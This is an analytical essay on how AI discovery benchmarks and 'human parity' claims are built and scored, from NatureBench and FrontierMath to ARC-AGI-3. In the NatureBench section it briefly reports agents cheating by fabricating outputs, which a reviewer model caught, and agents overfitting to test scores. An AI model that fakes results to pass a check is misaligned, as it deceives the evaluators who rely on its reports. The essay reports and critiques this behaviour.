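| Method only | The general type of equation and suitable ways to solve it | 29.10 | 49.57 | 45.80 |
| No method | Only the data, the goal and the required outputs | 26.62 | 51.60 | 40.70 |
| No method, with distractions | The same, plus irrelevant suggestions and chatter | 26.99 | 50.41 | 42.39 |

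The scores are marks out of 100, with partial credit, so an average of 50 doesn't mean that agents completed half of the projects.

Removing the detailed steps causes most of the loss. Also removing the method's name lowers scores by only another 2.5 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse without it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents are fairly good at choosing a method, and that their main difficulty is turning it into a working procedure.

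This seems to conflict with Clark's view that AI can already do most of the engineering in AI research and mainly lacks creativity. But at least in projects like the pattern one, the drop of about 22 points comes from withholding a discovery as well as instructions for carrying out the work. The full instructions include the equation, which a researcher would have to discover. With "method only", the agent learns that the equation has features such as weak damping and fourth-order terms, but must work out the equation for itself. It's also possible that the choice of method matters little when agents can't carry out the method anyway.

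To grade the work, the designers need a reference solution that gives the same result each time it runs. This excludes projects whose outcome nobody knows, and the agent never has to decide what to investigate. An agent can also succeed by recognizing a familiar type of problem. A model that has read about the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation may identify it from the pattern, and the data files contain the system's parameters under neutral names. Recognizing the right equation is a scientific skill, but it is different from finding a new one.

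It is also hard to tell from a final score where a project went wrong. Zhou and colleagues report that SciAgentArena, another 2026 benchmark, checks the agent's work at each step. This should make failures like these easier to locate.

### Beating a published result

The most demanding standard for grading an AI's work is the result that human scientists published. *NatureBench* (Yuru Wang, Lejun Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 90 tasks made from papers in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Nature Methods* and other Nature journals. An agent gets the problem and the data, but not the paper's method. It has four hours, usually one graphics processor, and no web search.

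Each paper uses its own measure of success, so the team converts the results to a common scale, the relative gap:

g = d × (agent's score − published score) / |published score|

Here d is +1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower ones are. For tasks with several datasets, the team averages g across them. An agent matches the published result if g is at least 0, and clearly beats it if g is above 0.1, an improvement of more than 10%.

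In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 performed best of 12 models. It clearly beat the published result in 16 of 90 tasks (17.8%) and at least matched it in 43 (47.8%). Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, so these figures are best treated as historical.

The 10% threshold is also harder to reach for some tasks than for others. If a measure can't go above 1 and the paper reports 0.95, no agent can improve on that result by 10%. Such a ceiling may explain why, in the relational reasoning tasks, most models matched 60% of the published results but none clearly beat any of them.

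The team examined how ten of the models succeeded, using 900 of their runs. In 45.5% of the successes, the agent turned the scientific problem into a standard prediction task and trained a model to solve it. Tuning, larger models and other general engineering explained most of the rest. Only 8.3% came from an alternative method based on reasoning about the science. Wang, Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that agents succeed by translating problems into familiar terms, without inventing much. That's fair, but most of the source papers also adapted established methods to new scientific problems. The human researchers' larger contribution may have been to see that the problem was worth solving and could be solved this way, and the benchmark provides that part to the agent.

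Failure also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent lacked ideas. The team attributes 45.1% of failures to a poor choice of method and 24.4% to running out of time or computing power. But when the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the original papers and had it try to reproduce their methods, it came within 5% of the published result, or did better, in only 30 of the 90 tasks. Without the papers, it matched or beat the published result in 33. Knowing the human method therefore helped little under these conditions, which suggests that execution and the limited budget held the agent back at least as much as its choice of method.

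An agent can pass these tasks without discovering anything. It can submit as many answers as it likes, see its exact score on the test data each time, and keep whatever happens to work on that data. It can focus on a single measure when the original researchers were balancing several. It may also have seen the paper in training, in which case it could reproduce the method that was removed from the task. Testing against unpublished papers avoids this last problem.

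Some agents cheated more directly, for example by making up outputs. Another model reviewed each run afterwards and rejected 13 of GPT-5.5's submissions, but none from Opus 4.6 or 4.7. The reviewer, like Opus, was a Claude model, so the check is worth repeating with a non-Claude model.

The tasks also represent a narrow part of science. The team started with about 5,500 articles, of which about 2,500 reported research. It kept only those with a machine-learning problem at their core, public data of manageable size, and a result that a computer could score. It excluded laboratory experiments and pure theory from the start. The 17.8% therefore measures performance on machine learning applied to science, which is closer to AI R&D than most research in *Nature* journals is.

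A published baseline can also be easy to beat. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents tried to improve on published baselines in 20 scientific machine-learning benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average improvement of 10.4%. Three benchmarks account for about 60% of its total improvement, and its average on the other 17 was about 5%. One of the three was Mars-Bench, where Opus 4.6 improved on the baseline by 46.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 45.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 43.9%. These gains are large and nearly equal, most likely because the baseline left obvious room for improvement.

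## Unsolved problems as a test of discovery

An unsolved problem has no published method to copy and no weak baseline to beat. An AI system that solves one has found something new to everyone, so there is little doubt that the discovery is real. But such a test has no answer key, so its designers need another way to recognize a correct answer.

### Problems that a program can check

The research organization Epoch AI built its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems around solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. One of the problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill a grid of that size, far too many to try, but a computer can check a proposed solution by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows.

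According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose the unsolved problems and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviews them. At the lowest of four levels, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. At the highest, a solution would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. Each problem has its own verifier, a program that checks solutions. Epoch gives leading models four tries at each problem and lets them run code and search the web.

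OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers. Unlike an ordinary benchmark's answer key, a verifier contains no solution for a model to memorize. The access mainly lets OpenAI check its own attempts, though a company could also use it to look for wrong answers that a faulty verifier would accept.

This way of checking limits what the benchmark can include. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and no single object would settle them. A verifier that checks matrices also cannot accept a proof that no such matrix exists. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that a verifier could accept, so even a perfect mathematician would probably fall short of a full score.

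The benchmark had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Epoch AI retires each problem when somebody solves it, so it publishes no percentage scores. The change log on its *FrontierMath* page shows how hard it can be to assign credit. On 11 August, Epoch marked a problem about the Mathieu group M23 as solved by humans, because one of the solvers had said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. The next day, it provisionally credited AI with solving the Hadamard matrix problem, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude. In September, it added a third label, "human + AI", for solutions that probably needed AI but were not reached by AI alone.

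### Proofs that people or computers must read

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős considered how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any ε > 0 once n is large enough. No single arrangement of points can refute this, because the conjecture allows exceptions when n is small. A disproof needs an infinite series of larger and larger arrangements, and a proof that their number of unit distances grows faster than the conjecture allows.

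An internal OpenAI model produced such a disproof in May 2026. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians verified it. This required them to follow the argument and check each step, as a journal's referees would.

Some results take far less reading to check. In July Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture is that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. One can check a counterexample by calculating a determinant and showing that the map sends two different points to the same point. Fortune (2026) reported that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning.

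Expert readers are scarce, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses a computer to check proofs. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website collecting Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The benchmark states each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A model must prove either the conjecture or its negation. A separate program then checks that the model has proved exactly the given statement, with no extra assumptions.

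The first problem on Erdős's list concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. One example is {1, 2, 4, 8}, and another is {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest member of such a set with n numbers must be at least c × 2ⁿ, for some fixed c > 0. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, however small c is, some such set has a largest member below c × 2ⁿ. The proof assistant Lean confirmed the proof before any mathematician had fully understood it.

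A computer check guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean. If that statement differs from the original problem, a correct proof may not solve the problem, so a person still has to compare the two. Lean can also make a model look weaker than it is, because a correct argument may depend on standard results not yet in Lean's mathematical library, and the model must then prove those as well.

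Solving an open problem produces a new answer, but not necessarily a new idea. Bloom notes that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques. He considers the unit distance conjecture different because mathematicians had written many papers on it. Yet in July 2026 Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques. It hoped that its open problems would show when a model first developed new theory.

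### The number of problems tried

A model that solves ten problems out of ten is far more reliable than one that solves ten out of ten thousand, but the two look the same if their companies announce only the successes. Adamczewski and Bloom call such a list of successes "a numerator without a denominator". They built their benchmark partly in response to the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained in a 2026 lecture that AI's successes in mathematics had mostly not come from controlled tests.

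In the main test, five models each had one attempt at every one of the 68 conjectures, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. At that success rate, a solution costs about $10,000, which is cheap for a result worth publishing in a leading journal. The team then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

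| Erdős problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Networks that must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
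| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. They included 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures, none of which was solved. Someone who saw only the five proofs would not know about the cost or the failed attempts. Repeated attempts also raise the apparent success rate. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts.

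In its largest release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which lowers the rate to about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. Harder problems, rather than a worse model, could explain the fall, since a company can change its success rate a good deal by choosing easier or harder problems.

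Each result took about three hours of computing on average, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. About 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. Some results were very important. One concerned the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all these zeros have real part 1/2, and the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. OpenAI said this proof did not come from its standard procedure, so the proof probably took much more than three hours of computing.

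Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, working with internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. Thirty-two were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Because the count covers only the most-mentioned problems, a company can't inflate it by trying thousands of easy ones. It includes solutions that people reached with heavy help from AI, so it measures what people and AI achieve together.

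The wave of solutions also leaves fewer problems for testing AI. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Those proofs may appear in later models' training data, so Epoch will have to compare models on the problems that remain. The solved problems are hard to replace. Anyone can invent an open question, such as the value of a very distant digit of π, but Tao (2026) points out that most such questions teach nothing, so good problems can run short even when open questions are plentiful.

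### How far discovery has sped up

If AI is making many discoveries, the total number of discoveries should be rising faster. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for such a change in *How much has discovery accelerated?* It found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, a likely but smaller one in mathematics, and no clear change in optimization (the search for faster or more efficient algorithms).

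| Vulnerabilities disclosed | All of 2025 | 2026, part of year |
|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) |

The number of serious flaws found may not have increased as much as the number of reports. Of the 15 cURL vulnerabilities marked as AI discoveries, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of vulnerabilities attackers have exploited has also grown much more slowly than the number of reports, though attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

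Progress in mathematics is harder to count because results differ so much in value. Mathematicians submitted 743 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in July 2026, twice as many as in January, but that doesn't mean they made twice as many discoveries. Lists of famous problems are more selective, but before 2026 mathematicians solved so few of those problems each year that a change in pace was hard to see. METR found three AI-assisted solutions to problems on five such lists and called this weak evidence of acceleration. The events of the autumn have made that evidence much stronger.

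The Erdős list is longer, but its dates are unreliable. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of its problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. A graph of status changes would therefore mix new proofs with old ones that somebody had just found. METR used the publication years of the solutions instead, but warned that these were also unreliable.

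For optimization, METR followed seven long-running records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model in a public contest. AI had contributed to two of them but had not clearly changed the pace of either. METR called this somewhat puzzling, because several teams had reported that AI was good at such work. Companies may keep their best algorithms secret, or people may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities. METR thinks the right explanation could reveal a good deal about how near recursive self-improvement is.

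### When checking needs a laboratory

Mathematics and computer science are unusual in that a computer can do much of the checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that AI agents make ideas easy to produce, but testing remains slow because cells need time to grow and chemical reactions need time to finish. In one of its examples, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and DeepMind's Co-Scientist chose three. Two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked in tests on live human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. This result is encouraging, but DeepMind both made the tool and picked the example, and a drug that works on cells can still fail in patients.

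A dispute over an enzyme system shows how much can remain uncertain after a discovery is announced. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists have adapted to edit genes. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reported that the new system's function was still unknown in early October. A computer can confirm that the genes are in a database, but finding out what the enzymes do takes experiments.

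The credit is also in doubt. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, September 2026) had reported Anthropic's statement that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. A full record of the agents' instructions and searches would help show how much of the idea came from the agents.

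Mathematicians also argue about credit, as the M23 ruling shows, and they cannot use Lean to check whether an idea is original. But they can be certain that a theorem is true while they argue. In the enzyme case, scientists had to judge who deserved credit before anyone knew what had been discovered.

### Parity with a human score of zero

Humans score zero on a list of unsolved problems, so a model that solves none has reached human parity and a model that solves one has exceeded it. That zero is a poor measure of human ability, because the designers remove any problem that a person solves first. Epoch dropped one for that reason while assembling FrontierMath: Open Problems.

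The rate at which problems are solved makes a better baseline. *How much has discovery accelerated?* counts 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, or just under two a year. Of djbinder's 100 most-discussed problems, people never solved more than four in a year before 2026, and then 32 were solved in six months. By that standard, mathematics has moved far faster with AI than without it. However, the baseline comes from a whole profession that was dividing its time among many other problems.

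Tests can also use problems that people have solved but not yet published. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten such problems to solve in 24 hours without human help. Thirty experts graded the answers. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Mathematicians had solved all ten, but as with the 100% line for humans on DiG-bench, this does not mean that any one person could have solved them all, especially in a day.

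Epoch's second level of difficulty consists of problems that a strong researcher would be happy to solve as a typical piece of work, which suggests a baseline closer to an individual. A model that solved these regularly would match such a researcher at solving problems, but research also involves finding them. Daniel Litt, one of Epoch's three editors, has written that working out what the crucial intermediate results should say is often much harder than proving them. The people who posed the problems in these benchmarks had already worked out what the main statements should say.

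## What "human parity" measures

People score zero on unsolved problems and 100% on DiG-bench, but neither score describes a typical person. Both result from how the designers chose the tasks and counted successes. A claim that AI has reached human parity therefore means little until we know which human score the model has matched.

### Who takes the test

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) points out that many human baselines come from people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or online workers. Whether a model reaches human parity can depend on who is recruited. Experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Most adults would do far worse, so a model could overtake the public long before it overtook the experts.

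Romero and colleagues prefer to rate each question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. If that share is p, the question's level is −log_B(p), where B is a constant they estimate from test results. With B = 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. But nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the team had a language model adjust the results of school tests and other studies for differences in age, education and language. The accuracy of the levels depends on those adjustments.

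Expert baselines also differ. *Buildrix* (2026), a benchmark for building engineering, lists other benchmarks' human comparisons. MLE-bench compares AI with entrants in machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, while GDPval uses work by professionals in 44 occupations. A model that matches the median competition entrant may not have matched a working professional.

DiG-bench's players loved puzzles, so they were probably better at the games than the public would be. Clark's forecast concerns AI research, so the most relevant comparison would be with AI researchers. Some of the academics who played may have been AI researchers, but Battleday and colleagues report only aggregate results for humans.

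### One player or any player

Suppose 20 people each play all 70 games, and each has a 30% chance of winning any given game. Each player wins 21 games on average. The chance that at least one of the 20 wins a particular game is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or about 99.9%, and the chance that every game is won by at least one player is about 95%. A chart could then show humans at 100% even though the typical player won fewer than a third of the games.

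| People who try each game | Chance that someone wins a given game | Expected games won by someone, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21 |
| 2 | 51% | 36 |
| 5 | 83% | 58 |
| 10 | 97% | 68 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 70 |

Nobody in this table gets any better at the games. The pooled score rises only because more people try.

The calculation assumes that the games are equally hard and that the players' results are independent. If all 20 people won the same 21 games, pooling their results would add nothing. Real results fall in between. The eight models that played all of DiG-bench in the basic harness would have won about 63 games between them if their wins had been independent. They won 57, because the weaker models mostly won games that Claude Opus 5 also won.

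DiG-bench's 100% human score is pooled in this way, and Battleday and colleagues publish no score for the average or best player. So when Clark compared the best models' 20% on the hardest games with people's 100%, he was comparing individual models with all the players combined.

The fairest available comparison is between the models' pooled total of 57 games and people's pooled total of 70. It still favours people, but the two totals may not reflect equal numbers of attempts, since most models played each game once and the paper doesn't say how many people tried each game. Opus 5's own total of 50 games would be better compared with a single person's score, which the paper doesn't give.

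Clark's forecast could therefore mean two very different things. To reach the line on the chart by mid-2027, one model would have to win all 70 games, which perhaps no person has done. It might need far fewer wins to match the average player, which Opus 5 may already have done in August 2026. Battleday and colleagues could largely settle this by publishing each player's results.

A pooled baseline is suitable for testing whether AI can find things that no human could, because a discovery needs only one person to make it, but it is a poor guide to whether a model could replace a researcher.

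### Time, tools and attempts

The conditions of a test can change whether humans or AI score higher, even when the people and questions stay the same. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of conditions on people's accuracy, using 960 questions about pictures from ten existing benchmarks. In the hardest condition, participants saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked. Online participants averaged 66.9% accuracy in the hardest condition and 81.0% in the easiest.

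The team also tested 20 models, most of them small or fairly old. Thirteen beat the people who saw the picture only briefly, but only six beat the people who could take their time. A developer could truthfully report either result as a comparison with humans.

An 80-millisecond glimpse is clearly not a fair test, but readers often can't tell what conditions people were tested under. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this type. Fifty-two gave no human score, another 28 gave one without the number of participants, and only one mentioned a time limit.

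Unlimited time doesn't guarantee that people do their best, either. On V*, a benchmark for finding small details in large images, the published human score is about 99%, but participants in the study reached only 61% even in the easiest condition. They couldn't zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on their screens.

DiG-bench gave people and models the same information but didn't equalize effort. People could play for as long as they were willing, while most of the commercial models had a $200 cap per game. At $50 an hour, $200 would pay a person for four hours, so a comparison at equal cost might give quite different results from one at equal time.

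### How a time limit changed the winner

RE-Bench, which METR introduced in 2024, shows how much a comparison with humans can depend on the time allowed. It has seven tasks in AI research engineering, such as fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 or speeding up a program that runs on a graphics processor. Each task comes with working code for the participant to improve. The starting code scores 0, and a reference solution that an expert spent well over eight hours developing scores 1.

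METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes the human baseline. Sixty-one machine-learning experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. METR recruited them through its staff's professional networks, its own job applicant pool and outreach to graduate students. They could use language models, so the baseline reflects experts with AI assistance. METR asked them to get a good score within two hours and the best score they could by the end of the eighth hour. They averaged 0.64 after eight hours.

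The best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts when given two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when given 32 hours, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*. One likely reason is that people need much of the first two hours to understand the code and set up experiments, while an agent can start trying changes within minutes. The ratios also depend on the scale. The starting code scores 0, so "four times as high" means four times the improvement, which is easier to achieve when the experts have barely begun to improve the code.

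METR took the best of four different experts' eight-hour attempts and treated it as the result of 32 hours' work, though no expert worked for that long. This is another pooled score, though the pool is much smaller than DiG-bench's may be. One person with 32 hours could build on what they learned on the first day, which four people working separately cannot do, but four people may bring four different ideas. METR acknowledges that its method might not reflect how people would perform with more time.

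METR similarly gave the AI model DeepSeek-V3 more time by doing repeated 30-minute runs and keeping the best result, so a four-hour budget meant eight separate runs. METR left out one of the seven tasks because models often did well on it by luck, and keeping the best of many runs would have rewarded that luck.

In the same evaluation, METR estimated that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well in eight hours as an expert at the 24th percentile. This is more useful than a verdict of "below human level" because it shows that the model matched or beat roughly a quarter of the experts.

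The agents have since improved a great deal. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best AI score as 0.61 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later. The later score, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, is above the reference solution and well above the experts' eight-hour average. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which uses METR's records of whether each run succeeded or failed, lists a success rate of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 62% for Opus 4.5.

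These newer scores come from agents alone, so they don't show who would win a 32-hour contest now. But the experts' old lead is no longer good evidence that people are ahead. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and the 2024 result is a good example. The tasks also remain much tidier than real AI research. Epoch AI notes that they give clear, quick feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, so a high score doesn't imply that AI can automate the whole job.

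### Succeeding once or every time

A person who can count the mugs in one photograph can usually count them in the next, but models are less predictable, and an average score can hide this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 136 elementary problems, each in four slightly different versions, or 544 questions in all. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Every model answered every question six times.

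The ordinary score is the share of answers that are correct. The stricter score is the chance that a model gives 16 correct answers in a row, four for each version of a problem. To calculate it, the team takes the number of correct answers out of six, c, and works out the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The team then multiplies the results for the four versions. A model that answers correctly all 24 times scores 100% on that problem by either measure. If it makes one mistake, the ordinary score falls only to 96%, but the strict score falls to 33%, because C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15.

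The top five models scored 96% to 98% on the ordinary measure and averaged 86% on the strict one. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell from 97.8% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not in the top five, fell from 91.2% to 63.0%. Random slips explain only part of the drop, because across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, even though it could usually answer other versions of the same problem.

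The study doesn't establish that people are more reliable than models at simple tasks. Four people each tried the original version of every problem once, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. The top models scored higher on a single try. The people didn't repeat any questions or answer the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%. If a person had a 90.8% chance on each version and the mistakes were independent, they would get all four versions right only 68% of the time. Someone who had understood the first version would probably do better, but we don't know by how much.

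The choice of questions also affects the comparison. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 problems, on which people scored 80.3%. They removed ambiguous problems and kept only those that at least three of the four people had solved, which helped raise the human score to 90.8%. If a problem counted as solved when anyone solved it, as on DiG-bench, the human score on the final set would be 100%. The team also chose questions that at least one of an earlier group of models got wrong, which makes the test harder for models than an ordinary sample of easy questions.

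People and models also find different kinds of questions hard, which an average doesn't show. On the initial problems, people did best on questions about images (84%) and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones (76%). Models did the opposite on the final set, scoring 83% on images and 98% on mathematics and rules. A designer could move the models' average above or below people's just by changing the mix of questions.

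How much reliability matters depends on the kind of discovery. If a computer can check a proof, one correct proof in a hundred attempts is enough, and the failures cost only money. Reliability matters much more when each check takes weeks in a laboratory, or when an agent must complete a long project alone. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and can't recover from mistakes, would finish a 50-step project about 36% of the time.

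*ResearchGym* (2026) found this kind of unevenness in AI research tasks, where the human baseline is the best published result. An agent running on GPT-5 sometimes matched or beat that result, but its scores varied widely between runs and many attempts failed. Reporting the best of three runs would make such an agent look much more dependable than it is.

### Old baselines and uncertain ties

Human scores can also go out of date. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. The human baseline is the superforecasters' median forecast, which is also a kind of pooled score, since taking the median tends to cancel out individual errors.

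The institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024, and used a statistical method to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. It acknowledged that this method becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* recounts that the forecasting company Good Judgment objected to the comparison because the human forecasts all came from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving.

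"Statistically indistinguishable" is also a weaker claim than "equal". It means the data don't show a clear difference, either because the two sides are equally good or because there are too few results to tell them apart. A benchmark with 70 games, most of which each model plays once, could easily have too few results.

### What to report

Readers could catch most of these problems if parity announcements gave enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI tests in chemistry and biology, calls for the human scores, their uncertainty and any differences between the human and AI tests. If the human and AI results use different summary statistics, such as an average for the model and a best score for people, the report must justify the choice. Kang and colleagues also recommend reporting the number of participants for each question and how much they agreed.

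For a discovery benchmark, a claim of human parity should state:

- who the people were, how many took part, when they did so, and how the testers found them;
- whether the human score belongs to an average person, the best person or anyone who succeeded, and whether the model's score follows the same rule;
- how much time and money each side could spend, which tools it had, and how many attempts it made;
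- whether one success was enough or the model had to succeed repeatedly;
- how the designers chose the tasks, and how uncertain both scores are.

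## What happened when models reached human scores

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer than most benchmarks to meeting the criteria on that list. Its designers recruited people specifically for the test, published the rule for turning their play into a baseline, and reported what each model's run cost. A model matched the baseline in September 2026, six months after the benchmark's release.

### How ARC-AGI-3 sets its baseline

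The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or what the goal is. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules learned earlier. The ARC Prize Foundation left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures so the games would depend only on ideas nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist and can block each other. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for tests of companies' models, and 55 are for a competition.

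The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, ten per game. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two of its ten testers cleared every level on the first attempt. This rule guarantees the foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is another pooled score.

The baseline for a level is the number of actions taken by the middle tester among those who finished it (with an even number of finishers, the slower of the middle two). If that number is h and a model takes a actions, its score for the level is:

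S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A model that completes only the first three levels of a six-level game, at human pace, scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29%.

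A score of 100% thus describes a player who clears every level about as fast as the median finisher of that level, which few people did. The median finisher of a late level is probably better than most players, since many weaker players never got that far. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the official play logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

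### From under 1% to 100%

In March the best of four leading models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record of 30.2% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported that the new model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that keeps the model's reasoning between moves. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, three more models passed 97% over the next two months before GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November.

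| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores for November come from two posts by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming the harness, but it is so far above the standard-harness score that it almost certainly comes from the other harness. Which model scores higher depends on the harness, since Fable 5.2 leads by about nine points in one column and trails by about two in the other.

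At maximum effort, in the harness that preserves its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to solve the games. Instead, models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it at roughly human pace once they understood it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had behaved similarly on DiG-bench, where it won nearly every game once it was told the rules.

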